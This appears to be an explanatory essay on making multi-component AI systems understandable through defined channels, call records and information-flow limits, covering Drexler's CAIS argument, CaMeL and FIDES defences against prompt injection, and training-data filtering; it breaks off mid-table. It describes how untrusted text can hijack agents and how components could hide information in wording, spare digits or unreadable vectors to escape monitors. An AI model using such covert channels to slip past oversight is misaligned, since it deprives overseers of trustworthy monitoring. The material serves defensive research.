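# Understanding AI systems through defined channels between components and records of which components are called

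## Where the idea comes from and what it claims

AI systems often consist of several parts, such as a language model, a search tool, a database and another model that checks the first one's answers. Engineers can usually see what each part receives and returns, but they cannot follow the computation inside the neural networks. Functional transparency means knowing what a system's parts do, receive and pass on, without knowing how they compute it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that this can support a good deal of understanding and control. Drexler, better known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, he mainly forecasts that advanced AI will arrive as a growing collection of task-focused services and need not take the form of one all-purpose agent. He called this comprehensive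 AI services, or CAIS. The argument about transparency is in section 9 and takes up four of the report's more than two hundred pages.

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, combines them with millions or billions of other numbers that training has fixed, and decodes the last list into a result. Anyone with access can print out all of these numbers, but hardly any of them will mean anything to the reader. Interpretability research tries to work out what patterns in the numbers represent. Drexler did not want safety to depend on that research succeeding. He wrote that opacity was the norm in deep learning and that it would be unwise to plan on this changing.

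The alternative is to look from outside, much as an auditor follows an invoice through a company, checking which desk received it, what figures it carried when it left, and where it went next. The auditor doesn't need to understand how anyone's brain works, but the paperwork must be complete and mean what it appears to mean. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from those two conditions.

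### An expense-claims assistant

A company might use an AI assistant to handle expense claims. An employee uploads a photo of a receipt and types a line about what the money was for. A part called the planner then decides which of six other parts to call, in what order and with what inputs.

| Component | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reader | Photograph of the receipt | Merchant, amount, currency, date |
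| Currency converter | Amount, currency, date | Amount in the company's currency |
| Policy checker | Category, amount, date, free-text note | Verdict under the company's expense rules |
| Calendar lookup | Employee, date | Calendar entries for that day |
| Payment drafter | Employee, approved amount | Draft payment for a person to release |
| Message writer | Outcome and the reason for it | Message to the employee |

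The planner and each of these tools are components, meaning parts of an AI system with their own inputs and outputs. Drexler calls them "services". The currency converter and the calendar lookup are ordinary software, and a programmer with the code can follow every step. The planner, receipt reader, policy checker and message writer are neural networks, so they are opaque components, meaning that an observer can record their inputs and outputs without understanding the computation in between.

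A channel is a route by which information passes from one component to another, and a message is one item of information sent over it. A defined channel is one that the designers intended and gave a stated format and meaning. The planner's link to the policy checker mostly qualifies, because the category comes from a fixed list, the amount is a number and the date is a date. The exception is the free-text note, which is for claims that no category quite fits, such as a dinner for six where two guests didn't come. The note is the least constrained part of the design because it can hold any sentence.

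### Four claims that can fail separately

In the same month as the report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, that condensed the transparency argument into two short paragraphs. He had read the report several times because he found it hard to understand, and many later readers know the idea through his summary. Both the report and the summary make four claims without distinguishing them, although the claims rest on quite different assumptions.

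The firmest of them concerns inputs, which limit the information a component can contain. Drexler argues that information missing from everything a system receives, in training and in use, will also be missing from the system's algorithms, state and outputs. The limit is inexact because a component can infer some things it is not given directly. A policy checker that sees a hotel bill dated in the week of a trade fair, for example, may in effect have the employee's whereabouts. But nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. The limit also applies along a chain of components, since no component can pass on information it does not have. This holds however the components encode their messages, even if humans cannot read any of them.

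Drexler extends the claim from information to skills, with weaker support. He writes that competencies far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", such as theorem-proving in a vision system. He argues that competing systems must deliver results with limited time, memory and training budget, so optimisation removes whatever does not serve the task. He allows that a component might still perform tasks nobody knows about, but not tasks that are both resource-intensive and irrelevant to what its users want. This argument does not rule out irrelevant tasks that use few resources, or resource-intensive ones that happen to help.

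The claim about interfaces is that the messages between components make the whole system readable. Shah's summary contains the strongest version, in which services interact through "clearly defined channels of communication" and the system is therefore interpretable and transparent even though each service may be opaque. Drexler writes more guardedly that designers can shape and monitor the flows between opaque components if they choose to, and that doing so gives them substantial high-level understanding. Shah thus treats Drexler's option as a property of the architecture. The difference matters because a channel with a stated format is readable only as long as the messages keep their stated meaning, and nothing in the argument about inputs guarantees that they will. Commenters on Shah's post already disagreed about whether messages would keep their meaning under joint training, in which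 developers train several components together on the final result.

When people cannot read a message, Drexler's fallback is to train another network to extract a particular kind of information from the opaque representation. A representation that supports an image-recognition task must contain image information, and one that fails to support the task probably lacks it. He makes an exception for "adversarially opaque" representations, which have been shaped to resist this sort of extraction.

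Developers who train a system with access to an efficient external resource can expect, under appropriate optimisation pressure, that the system will not develop an equivalent capability of its own. Using the capability will then involve using an identifiable resource. For example, a planner trained alongside a currency converter gains little by memorising exchange rates, so conversions show up as calls to the converter. Developers can also test the converter separately to confirm that it works. The claim depends mostly on the condition about optimisation pressure, because training makes duplication wasteful but not impossible. Shah's one-sentence version omits this condition, so a reader who meets the idea there will probably take it for a stronger claim than Drexler made.

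The remaining claim is that the components a system calls reveal what its task is about. Drexler describes this as a kind of "mind reading" (his quotation marks). Each kind of task has a footprint, the pattern of components it normally calls. Because footprints differ, an observer can recognise the task without understanding how any component does its part. His example is a system for organising food production that suddenly calls services useful in making neurotoxins. In the expense assistant, an ordinary foreign claim involves the receipt reader, the converter, the policy checker, the payment drafter and the message writer. A run that consults the calendar forty times and never calls the policy checker is doing something other than settling a claim. The evidence is in the call record, which engineers call a trace. It logs which component called which, when, with what input and what result.

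Some of these claims depend on others. Neither the input bound nor the footprint, at least in its crudest form, requires readable messages. But the footprint does require a complete call record, and the important capabilities must sit in parts that the planner has to call. This last requirement is met only if the claim about outside capabilities holds. If the planner can do everything itself, the call record will be accurate but nearly useless, because it will contain few calls.

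Drexler closes section 9 by saying that he lists possible control measures without asserting that any one of them will prove necessary or sufficient. Elsewhere in the report he lists other constraints that don't require understanding a network's representations, including limiting the information that goes into a model, limiting the model's size, and restoring it to an earlier saved state to control what it retains. He also grants that systems built from stable, well-tested components could show unexpected kinds of problematic behaviour.

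Shah worried instead that there might be few modular systems to apply the claims to. He had concluded from deep learning that a system trained end to end, as a single piece from raw input to final result, beats a structured one wherever developers can train it. This had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be under way in robotics. He expected modular systems to come first and then be replaced, task by task, as computing power, data and model capacity grew. Drexler replied by email, and Shah posted passages from the reply with his permission. Drexler argued that a single integrated agent appears to have an advantage only because hiding its mechanism inside an opaque box makes it look simple, but neither he nor Shah persuaded the other.

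### What large language models changed

The report came out just before OpenAI's GPT-2, and the systems that followed fitted neither man's picture exactly. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that the report had given him the impression, which Drexler might not have intended, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, companies train a few very large foundation models on general data and then adapt them to particular tasks at small additional cost. Barnett argued that if most important services descend from a handful of base models, a fault in a base model may turn up in all of its descendants. He thought this risk was loosely offset because development is concentrated in a few firms, which makes it easier to control.

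In the comments on his post, Barnett conceded that Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent a system of AI services would be. One critic went further, arguing that the field could have become modular but clearly had not, since three big laboratories each had one big model. Barnett replied that human assistants are also highly general, yet human work still divides into separate jobs. This seems right, though it is only a partial answer.

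Drexler (2023), in *The Open Agency Model*, similarly separated roles from the systems that fill them. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people use this help to choose a plan, and further systems carry out bounded pieces of it. Large models of any capability could in principle fill all of these roles, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". For large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug, he argued, the structure of the work and the need for accountability are reasons not to merge planning, decision, execution and auditing into one opaque process. Separate roles have also become easy to add, because where the same model can fill two of them, the second may need only a different prompt.

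In the expense assistant, this means that one general model could be the planner, the receipt reader, the policy checker and the message writer, under four sets of instructions. The table above would not change. Drexler's 2019 remark about absent skills no longer holds, since a general model that reads receipts may well be able to prove theorems. The reasoning behind the input claim still applies, but to less information. The model's training data now include a large share of everything people have written in public, so restricting its inputs can usefully limit its knowledge of particulars, such as this employee's name, but not its general knowledge. Barnett's point about shared ancestry also applies, because if the planner misreads an expense rule, a policy checker built on the same model may well misread it in the same way.

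Drexler also narrowed the readability requirement to plans in the open-agency scheme. Later components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, which forces some clarity on it, and people may be able to read it too, "with caveats". Evaluators can reject a plan that is poorly explained. In replies to readers that year, he accepted that the models developing proposals might exchange messages no human could follow, because he considered natural language inadequate for design work even among human engineers. Other AI systems might translate such messages, which he thought was worth pursuing but unwise to rely on.

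This differs greatly from a system in which every channel is defined. In the expense assistant, it would permit an unreadable exchange about whether a dinner counts as entertainment, as long as the resulting instruction (pay this employee this amount, under this rule) is clear. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected, with some justification, that an externalised plan is not enough and that developers should also interpret the model's internals. A reviewer can learn from a readable plan what the system is about to do, but not necessarily why it chose that plan over another or what it left out.

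In a later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) writes that specialised components and defined interfaces make it possible to isolate, monitor and constrain critical capabilities. He also predicts that models will stop coordinating through text and will instead pass one another vectors, the lists of numbers in which they represent meaning internally. Both can be true only if monitoring relies on something besides reading the messages.

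Drexler's example of the new kind of system is Biomni, from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. In a later overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says such compound systems have become dominant. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also favours specialisation and urges developers to pursue it over generality. Biomni's language model can call on more than three hundred named resources, so an observer could learn something about its task from a log of which ones it used, even if every message were a vector. The observer would learn much less about a task that the model completed on its own.

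## What a component can know, judged from its inputs

The claim about inputs is the firmest of the four because part of it is a theorem. Drexler's point that no component can pass on what it lacks corresponds to a result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. The inequality uses a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

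The sum runs over all pairs of values of X and Y. The result is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces an observer's uncertainty about X, and it is zero when the two have nothing to do with each other. Now suppose a component receives Y, has no other access to X, and produces an output Z. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, no processing of Y can produce something that reveals more about X than Y did. The proof is short. What Y and Z together reveal about X can be split in two ways:

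I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

In the identity I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), the vertical bar means "given", so I(X;Z|Y) is the information the output Z adds about X for someone who already knows the input Y. That term is zero because the component had only Y to work from. I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Suppose an employee has visited one of eight cities, all equally likely, so identifying the city takes three bits. Four of the cities use the euro, two use the pound, one uses the Swiss franc and one uses the Swedish krona. The currency on the receipt reveals 1.75 bits about the city on average. If the planner passes on only whether the currency was the euro, the next component receives one bit. However capable that component is, it cannot tell Paris from Rome from that bit alone. The same limit applies at each further step in a chain of components.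 It also applies to messages nobody can read, because the formula depends only on how often values occur together.

The theorem holds only if Y includes everything the component ever received that bears on X, which for a neural network includes its training data. Anything that follows from the inputs also counts as information the component has. A component that receives an amount and an exchange rate has the converted amount too, whether or not it does the multiplication, so designers gain little by withholding a conclusion while supplying the premises. The limit can also be far above what the component is able to extract from its inputs, since a photograph may contain details it cannot detect.

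### Allowing nothing through

A stricter requirement is that a secret should have no effect at all on what an observer sees. Security researchers call this noninterference, after a definition that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published in 1982. Let l stand for the inputs the observer may know, h for the inputs it may not, and O(l,h) for everything it sees. Noninterference requires that

O(l,h₁) = O(l,h₂)

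for every l and every pair of secrets h₁ and h₂. If someone swaps one secret for another, nothing visible changes. When a component's outputs are partly random, as a language model's usually are, the probabilities have to match instead.

The expense assistant can easily fail this test. The calendar lookup receives only an employee and a date. But if the planner calls it only when the policy checker finds a claim doubtful, anyone who reads the list of requests can see whose claims looked doubtful, even though neither field contains the verdict. To prevent this, the planner would have to call the lookup for every claim or for none.

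Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, consider noninterference too restrictive for AI agents because an agent that had used any tool capable of reading secret data could, in effect, no longer use any tool that writes where an outsider can look. They instead use a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from flowing directly into public places but does not limit what an outsider can infer from which tools the agent used and in what order. That seems a reasonable compromise for most office software, but the claimants in the calendar example would remain exposed, because a call that never happens carries no data to check.

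### Tracing sources through the expense assistant

Engineers can apply the input argument without measuring any bits. They draw a graph with a point for every component and every original source of data, and an arrow for every channel. Each original source gets a source label, a tag that says where data came from and is passed on to everything computed from it. Each component then collects the labels of everything with an arrow pointing to it:

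L(v) = own labels of v ∪ all labels L(u) for which there is an arrow u → v

The engineers repeat this until no set changes, which must happen eventually because the sets only grow and there are finitely many labels. If a component's set still lacks a label at the end, information from that label's source could not have reached the component by any route on the graph. The result doesn't cover routes missing from the graph, such as a shared file that somebody forgot to include.

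The procedure gives a correct but useless answer when applied directly to the expense assistant. Every tool returns its results to the planner and the planner calls every tool, so every component ends up with every label. To get a more useful answer, the engineers have to track individual values and what the planner had read when it produced each one.

Suppose the surrounding software copies the amount and the date into the policy checker's form, so the planner cannot alter them. The planner chooses the category after reading the employee's typed line and the receipt reader's result. It also has the staff record, which identifies the claimant. It consults the calendar before checking the policy only when a claim needs a free-text note.

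| Field sent to the policy checker | Sources that could have affected it |
|---|---|
| Amount | Receipt, exchange rates |
| Date | Receipt |
| Category | Typed line, receipt, staff record |
| Free-text note | Typed line, receipt, staff record, calendar |

Without the note, the calendar label is absent, and the engineers can conclude that nothing in the calendar reached the policy checker during this claim. The staff record label does appear, because the planner had the claimant's identity when it chose the category. Only limited information can pass this way, since the planner must pick from a fixed list. It cannot write a name, although it could in principle treat one employee's dinners differently from another's. Source labels alone do not show this limit, which depends on how many distinct messages a field can hold.

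No category fits the dinner for six that two guests missed, so the planner checks the calendar to see who had accepted and writes a note. The note carries the calendar label, as do the verdict and the message that the employee eventually receives. If the calendar also shows a clinic appointment that afternoon, the appointment could have reached the policy checker, but the planner may have written only that two guests were absent. The label records only what was possible, so someone would have to read the note to find out.

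To repair the design, the software could copy the employee's typed sentence into the note without involving the planner, which would make that sentence the note's only source. Or the calendar lookup could return only the number of guests who accepted. The calendar label would remain, but it would apply only to that small number.

Labels can also record permissions, which Costa and colleagues represent as sets of people. If a result draws on two documents, only people allowed to read both may read it, so the software takes the intersection of the two sets of readers. To track who could have influenced the result, it takes the union of the sets of people who could have influenced each document. Suppose the employee, the manager and the accounts department may all see the receipt, but only the employee and the manager may see the calendar. Accounts staff then can't read a note that draws on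 both. If they normally review the policy checker's verdicts, the engineers have found a design fault before anyone submits a claim.

### Labels in language-model agents

Two systems from 2025 apply this method to agents built on language models. Both are designed to stop text in an email or a web page from taking control of the agent, so their most important label is "untrusted". As before, the question is which data could have reached which component.

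CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed, divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read the emails or documents that the plan will handle. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads those and extracts the required items. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each value with labels that record its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

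This removes most of the difficulty with the expense assistant's graph. The planner's program specifies which value goes to which tool before any data arrive, so the planner no longer reads everything and then writes everything.

Nikolaou and colleagues take advantage of this with an extension that checks the program before it runs. They rank sources in four levels of trust, from text in the program itself, through the user's request and the output of outside tools, down to anything the quarantined model has produced. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted level among them. In one of their examples, a plan reads the messages in a channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address there, and sends a message to that address. The address has the lowest level of trust, so a rule requiring trusted recipients would block the plan before any tool ran. The checker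 allows for a loop running any number of times, so it blocks some safe plans but also catches violations that would appear only after several rounds. CaMeL still has to check rules that depend on actual values or lists of readers when it runs the program.

The planner in FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works more like an ordinary agent and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. This creates a problem for labels because nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced a model's reply, so the reply has to inherit the labels of everything in the prompt. Once one untrusted email is in the conversation, every later decision counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to identify the messages that mattered and regenerate the reply from those alone, but they keep the more cautious rule of inheriting every label.

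FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation has so far, the software puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, which receives the contents. In the expense assistant, the planner could pass the employee's sentence to the policy checker without reading it. If the planner needs information about the contents, it can ask an isolated model, whose answer goes into another variable. It can also read a variable directly, but then the whole conversation takes on that variable's label. The designers may make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, on the grounds that one bit gives untrusted text very little influence.

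### The cost in completed tasks

To measure how this affects task completion, Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads every tool result directly. The checks block a tool call when its labels break the policy, such as a bank transfer requested after untrusted text has entered the conversation. After the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark scored wrongly or the policy allowed, no attack in the benchmark succeeded against any planner with the checks on. The figures below are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged over five runs. The last row combines two of the researchers' task categories.

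| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks that a fixed series of steps can solve | 95.0 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 57.1 |

The headline result is that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner under the same checks. A company deciding whether to adopt label tracking would want to compare FIDES with its current agent, which probably has no checks. Moving from an agent without checks to FIDES lowers the average task completion rate over the four settings from 84 per cent to 50.

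The last row helps explain the loss. It gives the share of tasks that one fixed series of tool calls could solve whatever the data contained, and Costa and colleagues would expect FIDES to complete all of these with a perfect model. In travel, FIDES managed 41 per cent against a possible 90, mostly because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, it managed 68 per cent. With the checks switched off, FIDES trailed the basic planner by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 6.3 on o1. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so this part of the loss has probably shrunk further.

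In banking, by contrast, FIDES was already close to the limit, and a better model would hardly help. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. The 52.5 per cent may even be slightly too high. In one task, the planner was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without opening the description. The yes-or-no exception might recover some tasks of this type, but the experiment did not include it.

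*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more optimistic about CaMeL, calling its task performance on the same benchmark "comparable" while it stops nearly all the attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects some loss of performance, but less as models become better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for tasks the agent can plan in advance, but less so for tasks in which the next step depends on the contents of an untrusted document.

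Someone also has to supply the initial labels, and any errors in them propagate through the graph. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no such list of attacks to work from. Costa and colleagues also inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledged that people may have shared it more widely.

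### Removing knowledge from the training data

Neither system tracks what its language models learned in training. Testing that half of the argument requires training models with and without the information in question, which is expensive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological threats. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and filtered such text out of the data for some of them.

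The filter starts from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a second model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored many of them. The word list missed only about 2 per cent of the relevant documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged in a more varied test set were harmless.

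O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. Such tests can be misleading, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent and the strongly filtered model 35.4. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered the score from 36.3 per cent to 24.4, which is no better than guessing. It lowered the average on general tests only from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent.

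A model may score low because it lacks the facts or because it has them and does not produce them. Further training helps to distinguish these cases. The researchers used ordinary Wikipedia text to train models that had learned the facts and then been given a safeguard that suppresses them. The suppression quickly failed. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models. Wikipedia text on other subjects can disturb a safeguard but cannot supply missing facts, so this is good evidence that the filtered models lacked them. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, over ten times as much as the suppression methods withstood.

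Drexler's condition covers information received in use as well as in training, and the experiment shows that it needs to. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models now answered well. A search tool could undo much of the filtering in the same way.

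The remaining score of 35.4 per cent is hard to interpret. Some relevant documents may have passed the filter, the model may have worked out some answers from ordinary biology, or it may have exploited flaws in the test. There is some evidence for flaws, because scores often rose when the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, which should not teach correct facts. The researchers did not try to separate these explanations or test whether a much larger model could reconstruct the missing facts from related material. Inference would weaken Drexler's limit most if a larger model could do this.

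Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other groups removed toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. That fits the input argument, which helps judge what a component knows but is little help in predicting how it will behave.

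### What the limit means for a broadly trained model

The policy checker's neural network has two sources of information, the message it receives and the numbers that training fixed in it, called its weights. If Y is the message, W the weights and Z the verdict, the inequality becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W) = I(X;W) + I(X;Y|W)

I(X;W) is the information about X that the weights gained in training, and I(X;Y|W) is the information about X that the message adds for a reader who knows everything in the weights.

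The checker normally learns nothing from training about the details of a particular expense claim, such as the city an employee visited last week, because training ended before the trip. The designers then control the only way it could find out. But the checker may know something about the trip if the company trained the model further on old expense claims, which would show where this employee usually goes, or if the employee is a chief executive whose travel is reported in newspapers. I(X;W) is already large for general knowledge, such as which drugs treat which illnesses, and cutting fields from the message does not reduce it.

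General knowledge also makes specific facts easier to infer. Suppose that each of the eight cities holds a trade fair in a different week, and the employee went to one of the fairs. A model that has read the fairs' websites can get all three bits about the city from the date on the receipt, although a reader who doesn't know when the fairs take place can't learn anything about the city from it. Reducing the currency to a single bit therefore doesn't stop the model from identifying the city if the designers left the date in the next field. Source labels don't show this problem, because the date is correctly labeled "receipt" and nothing else. Someone has to check what a well-read recipient could infer from all the fields together.

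The same applies to messages that accumulate. The policy checker can infer little about an employee's health from one pharmacy receipt, but it might infer a course of treatment from a year of them. Restoring the checker to the same saved state before each claim, one of the constraints on Drexler's list, helps by leaving it only that claim to reason from. This protection ends if the company later trains the checker on its stored claims.

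Engineers can test whether the checker could infer the city by giving a strong model exactly the fields the checker receives and asking it to guess. Accurate guesses show that the fields reveal the city, but failure is weaker evidence that they don't, because a better model or a better question might succeed. O'Brien and colleagues note the same limit in their own attempts to recover filtered knowledge, which can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what they found.

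Withholding general knowledge is much harder because it requires training a model from scratch on filtered data. Most companies that use language models do not train their own. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider that trains its own model could leave sensitive facts out of it and keep them in a separate database that only trusted users can access. The facts would then reach the model as messages labeled with their source, and engineers could see from the graph which components might have received them.

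## How much information a message can carry

What a component has received limits what it can pass on. The format of its messages limits this further. A component that can send only sixteen different messages can convey no more than a choice among sixteen, whatever it knows. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry per message, in bits. It equals the base-2 logarithm of N, the number of distinct possible messages:

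C = log₂ N

Doubling N adds one bit of capacity. Engineers can work out the capacity from the message format alone, without running the system or knowing anything about the neural networks at either end.

### The message to the policy checker

Suppose the company has sixteen expense categories, which gives 4 bits. Amounts run from 0.01 to 1,000.00 in steps of one cent, so there are 100,000 of them, or 16.6 bits. The date is one of the last 365 days, or 8.5 bits. Any category can occur with any amount and any date, so the possibilities multiply and the bits add. The three fields allow 584 million different messages, which is about 29 bits.

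If the free-text note holds 200 characters, and each can be any of the 95 printable symbols on an ordinary keyboard, its capacity is 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,314 bits. That is about 98 per cent of the capacity of the whole message, so designers can narrow this channel substantially only by restricting the note.

The planner's choice of calls carries information too. If it makes ten calls and each can go to any of the six components, there are about 60 million possible sequences, or 25.8 bits. That is nearly as much as the three fixed fields hold, and anyone who reads the call record receives it even if the record omits the contents of every message. A single component learns less, because it sees only its own calls. Their number can be anything from zero to ten, which gives 3.5 bits. (The timing of the calls could add more, outside any defined channel.)

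How much a component can convey also depends on which fields it controls. In the design described earlier, ordinary software copies the amount and the date into the form, so the planner can't use them to convey anything. Without the note, the planner controls only the category, which can carry 4 bits. The amount and the date still give the policy checker information about the receipt.

Capacity is measured per message, so the total information a component can receive grows with the number of messages. If each claim can carry up to 4 bits, a policy checker that stores every claim could receive up to 1,000 bits from 250 of them.

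### From the ceiling to the actual leak

These figures are upper limits, and ordinary messages carry far less information. Most claims are for modest amounts in a few common categories, and nearly all possible 200-character strings are gibberish. But rejecting gibberish does not remove all the spare capacity. If a claim could have a thousand equally sensible notes, the choice among them can still carry about ten bits.

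Security researchers use quantitative information flow to measure how much an output reveals about a secret. The natural measure is mutual information, the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed that this average can rank two programs in the wrong order.

His example uses a secret employee number between 0 and 65,535, with every number equally likely. One program prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. A second program always prints the last three binary digits. The first program reveals the whole number one time in eight, while the second leaves an observer with only one chance in 8,192 of guessing it. But the first reveals 2.2 bits on average and the second reveals 3, so the average makes the second program look worse.

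Smith proposed measuring the chance that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. He called this the vulnerability, V, and it gives the leak as

leak = log₂ (V after seeing the output / V before)

By this measure, the program that sometimes prints everything leaks 13 bits and the other still leaks 3. Smith also proved that when a component always gives the same output for the same secret, and all secrets are equally likely, the leak is exactly log₂ of the number of different outputs the component can produce. This is also the component's capacity. In this case, counting only the outputs that can actually occur gives engineers the exact leak, not just an upper bound.

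Language models usually have some randomness in their outputs, and real secrets are rarely equally likely. The number of possible messages still limits what an observer can learn in those cases, because N possible messages can multiply the chance of a correct guess by N at most. If an observer has one chance in a million of guessing an employee's password, a four-bit message that contains only one of sixteen categories can raise it to at most sixteen in a million. A small capacity protects only secrets with many possible values, so the same four-bit limit doesn't protect a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the employee is on sick leave, which one bit is enough to reveal.

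When someone can ask repeated questions, engineers have to count the possible sequences of answers, because the capacity of a single answer doesn't determine how much a sequence can reveal. Smith compares a password check, where each wrong guess rules out one possibility, with a test of whether the guess is too high, which can rule out half of them. Both have two possible answers and therefore leak one bit by his measure. Suppose the company keeps its approval limit secret, and the policy checker's verdict shows whether an amount exceeds it. An employee who can submit trial claims could find the limit among 100,000 amounts in 17 attempts. If the verdict showed only whether an amount equalled the limit, 17 attempts would rule out at most 17 amounts.

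### What each format allows a reader to rule out

| Format | Example | Capacity in bits | What a reader can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | One of 16 categories | 4 | Any message that is not on the list |
| Number | Amount in cents, up to 1,000.00 | 16.6 | Values outside the range or between the steps |
| Structured record | Category, amount and date | 29.1 | Anything the fields have no place for |
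| Free text | Note of 200 characters | 1,314 | Open statements that are absent from the text |
| Vector | 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each | 65,536 | Almost nothing by inspection |

With fixed labels, engineers can list every possible message in advance and test how the policy checker responds to each one. They still can't rule out that the planner chooses between two plausible categories for a reason unrelated to the expense.

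How much information a number can carry depends on its format. Many programs store numbers in 64 bits by default, so an amount field without a check on range and precision has almost four times the capacity listed in the table. Extra information in the spare digits is likely to go unnoticed because people seldom read them. In a structured record, engineers can check each field separately, but they also have to fix the order of the fields and forbid optional extras. If three fields can appear in any order, their order can carry an additional 2.6 bits.

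Free text is the easiest format to read, but it is one of the hardest formats for limiting how much information a message can carry. Someone reading the note can see that it doesn't mention a clinic appointment, but the planner's choice of wording could still carry information about the employee. The reader can't tell from the note whether the planner writes "two guests absent" for some employees and "two guests did not attend" for others.

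A vector with 4,096 entries has about fifty times the capacity of the note, and people can't read it. Drexler's fallback, a trained extraction network, may find particular information in the vector but can't reliably rule anything out. Only the limit set by the sender's inputs remains. If Drexler is right that models will coordinate through vectors, the most important messages will move into the format observers can learn the least from.

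### Named concepts that carry more than their names

Spare capacity matters more if components use it, and the best evidence that they do comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) to make image classifiers easier to understand and correct. In these models, one network takes an image and scores each of a list of named concepts. A second network receives only the scores and produces the answer. For knee x-rays, the concepts are ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, and the answer is a four-level grade of arthritis. For photographs of birds, the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the answer is one of 200 species. A radiologist who thinks a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that score and see how the grade changes.

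The scores form a defined channel, but each score can carry more information than its concept requires. A score between 0 and 1 in the common 32-bit format can take about a billion values, so it can carry about 30 bits, even when the concept is a yes or no that needs only one bit.

Koh and colleagues trained the two networks in three ways. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept values, so it never sees the first network's scores until both are in use. In sequential training, it learns from the finished first network's scores. In joint training, both learn together to minimise

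error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how strongly the training insists on accurate concepts.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, then tested whether the x-ray scores contained only information about their concepts. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a network given that concept's true value. If the score contained only that information, the models should have done no better than that network. The table combines their results with those of Koh and colleagues. The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors in the grade.

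| Training | Bird species wrong, per cent | X-ray error, ten concepts | X-ray error, one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 0.435 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 0.418 | 0.56–0.76 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 0.418 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 17.5 | 0.441 | |
| True concept values supplied | | 0.16 | 0.59–0.80 |

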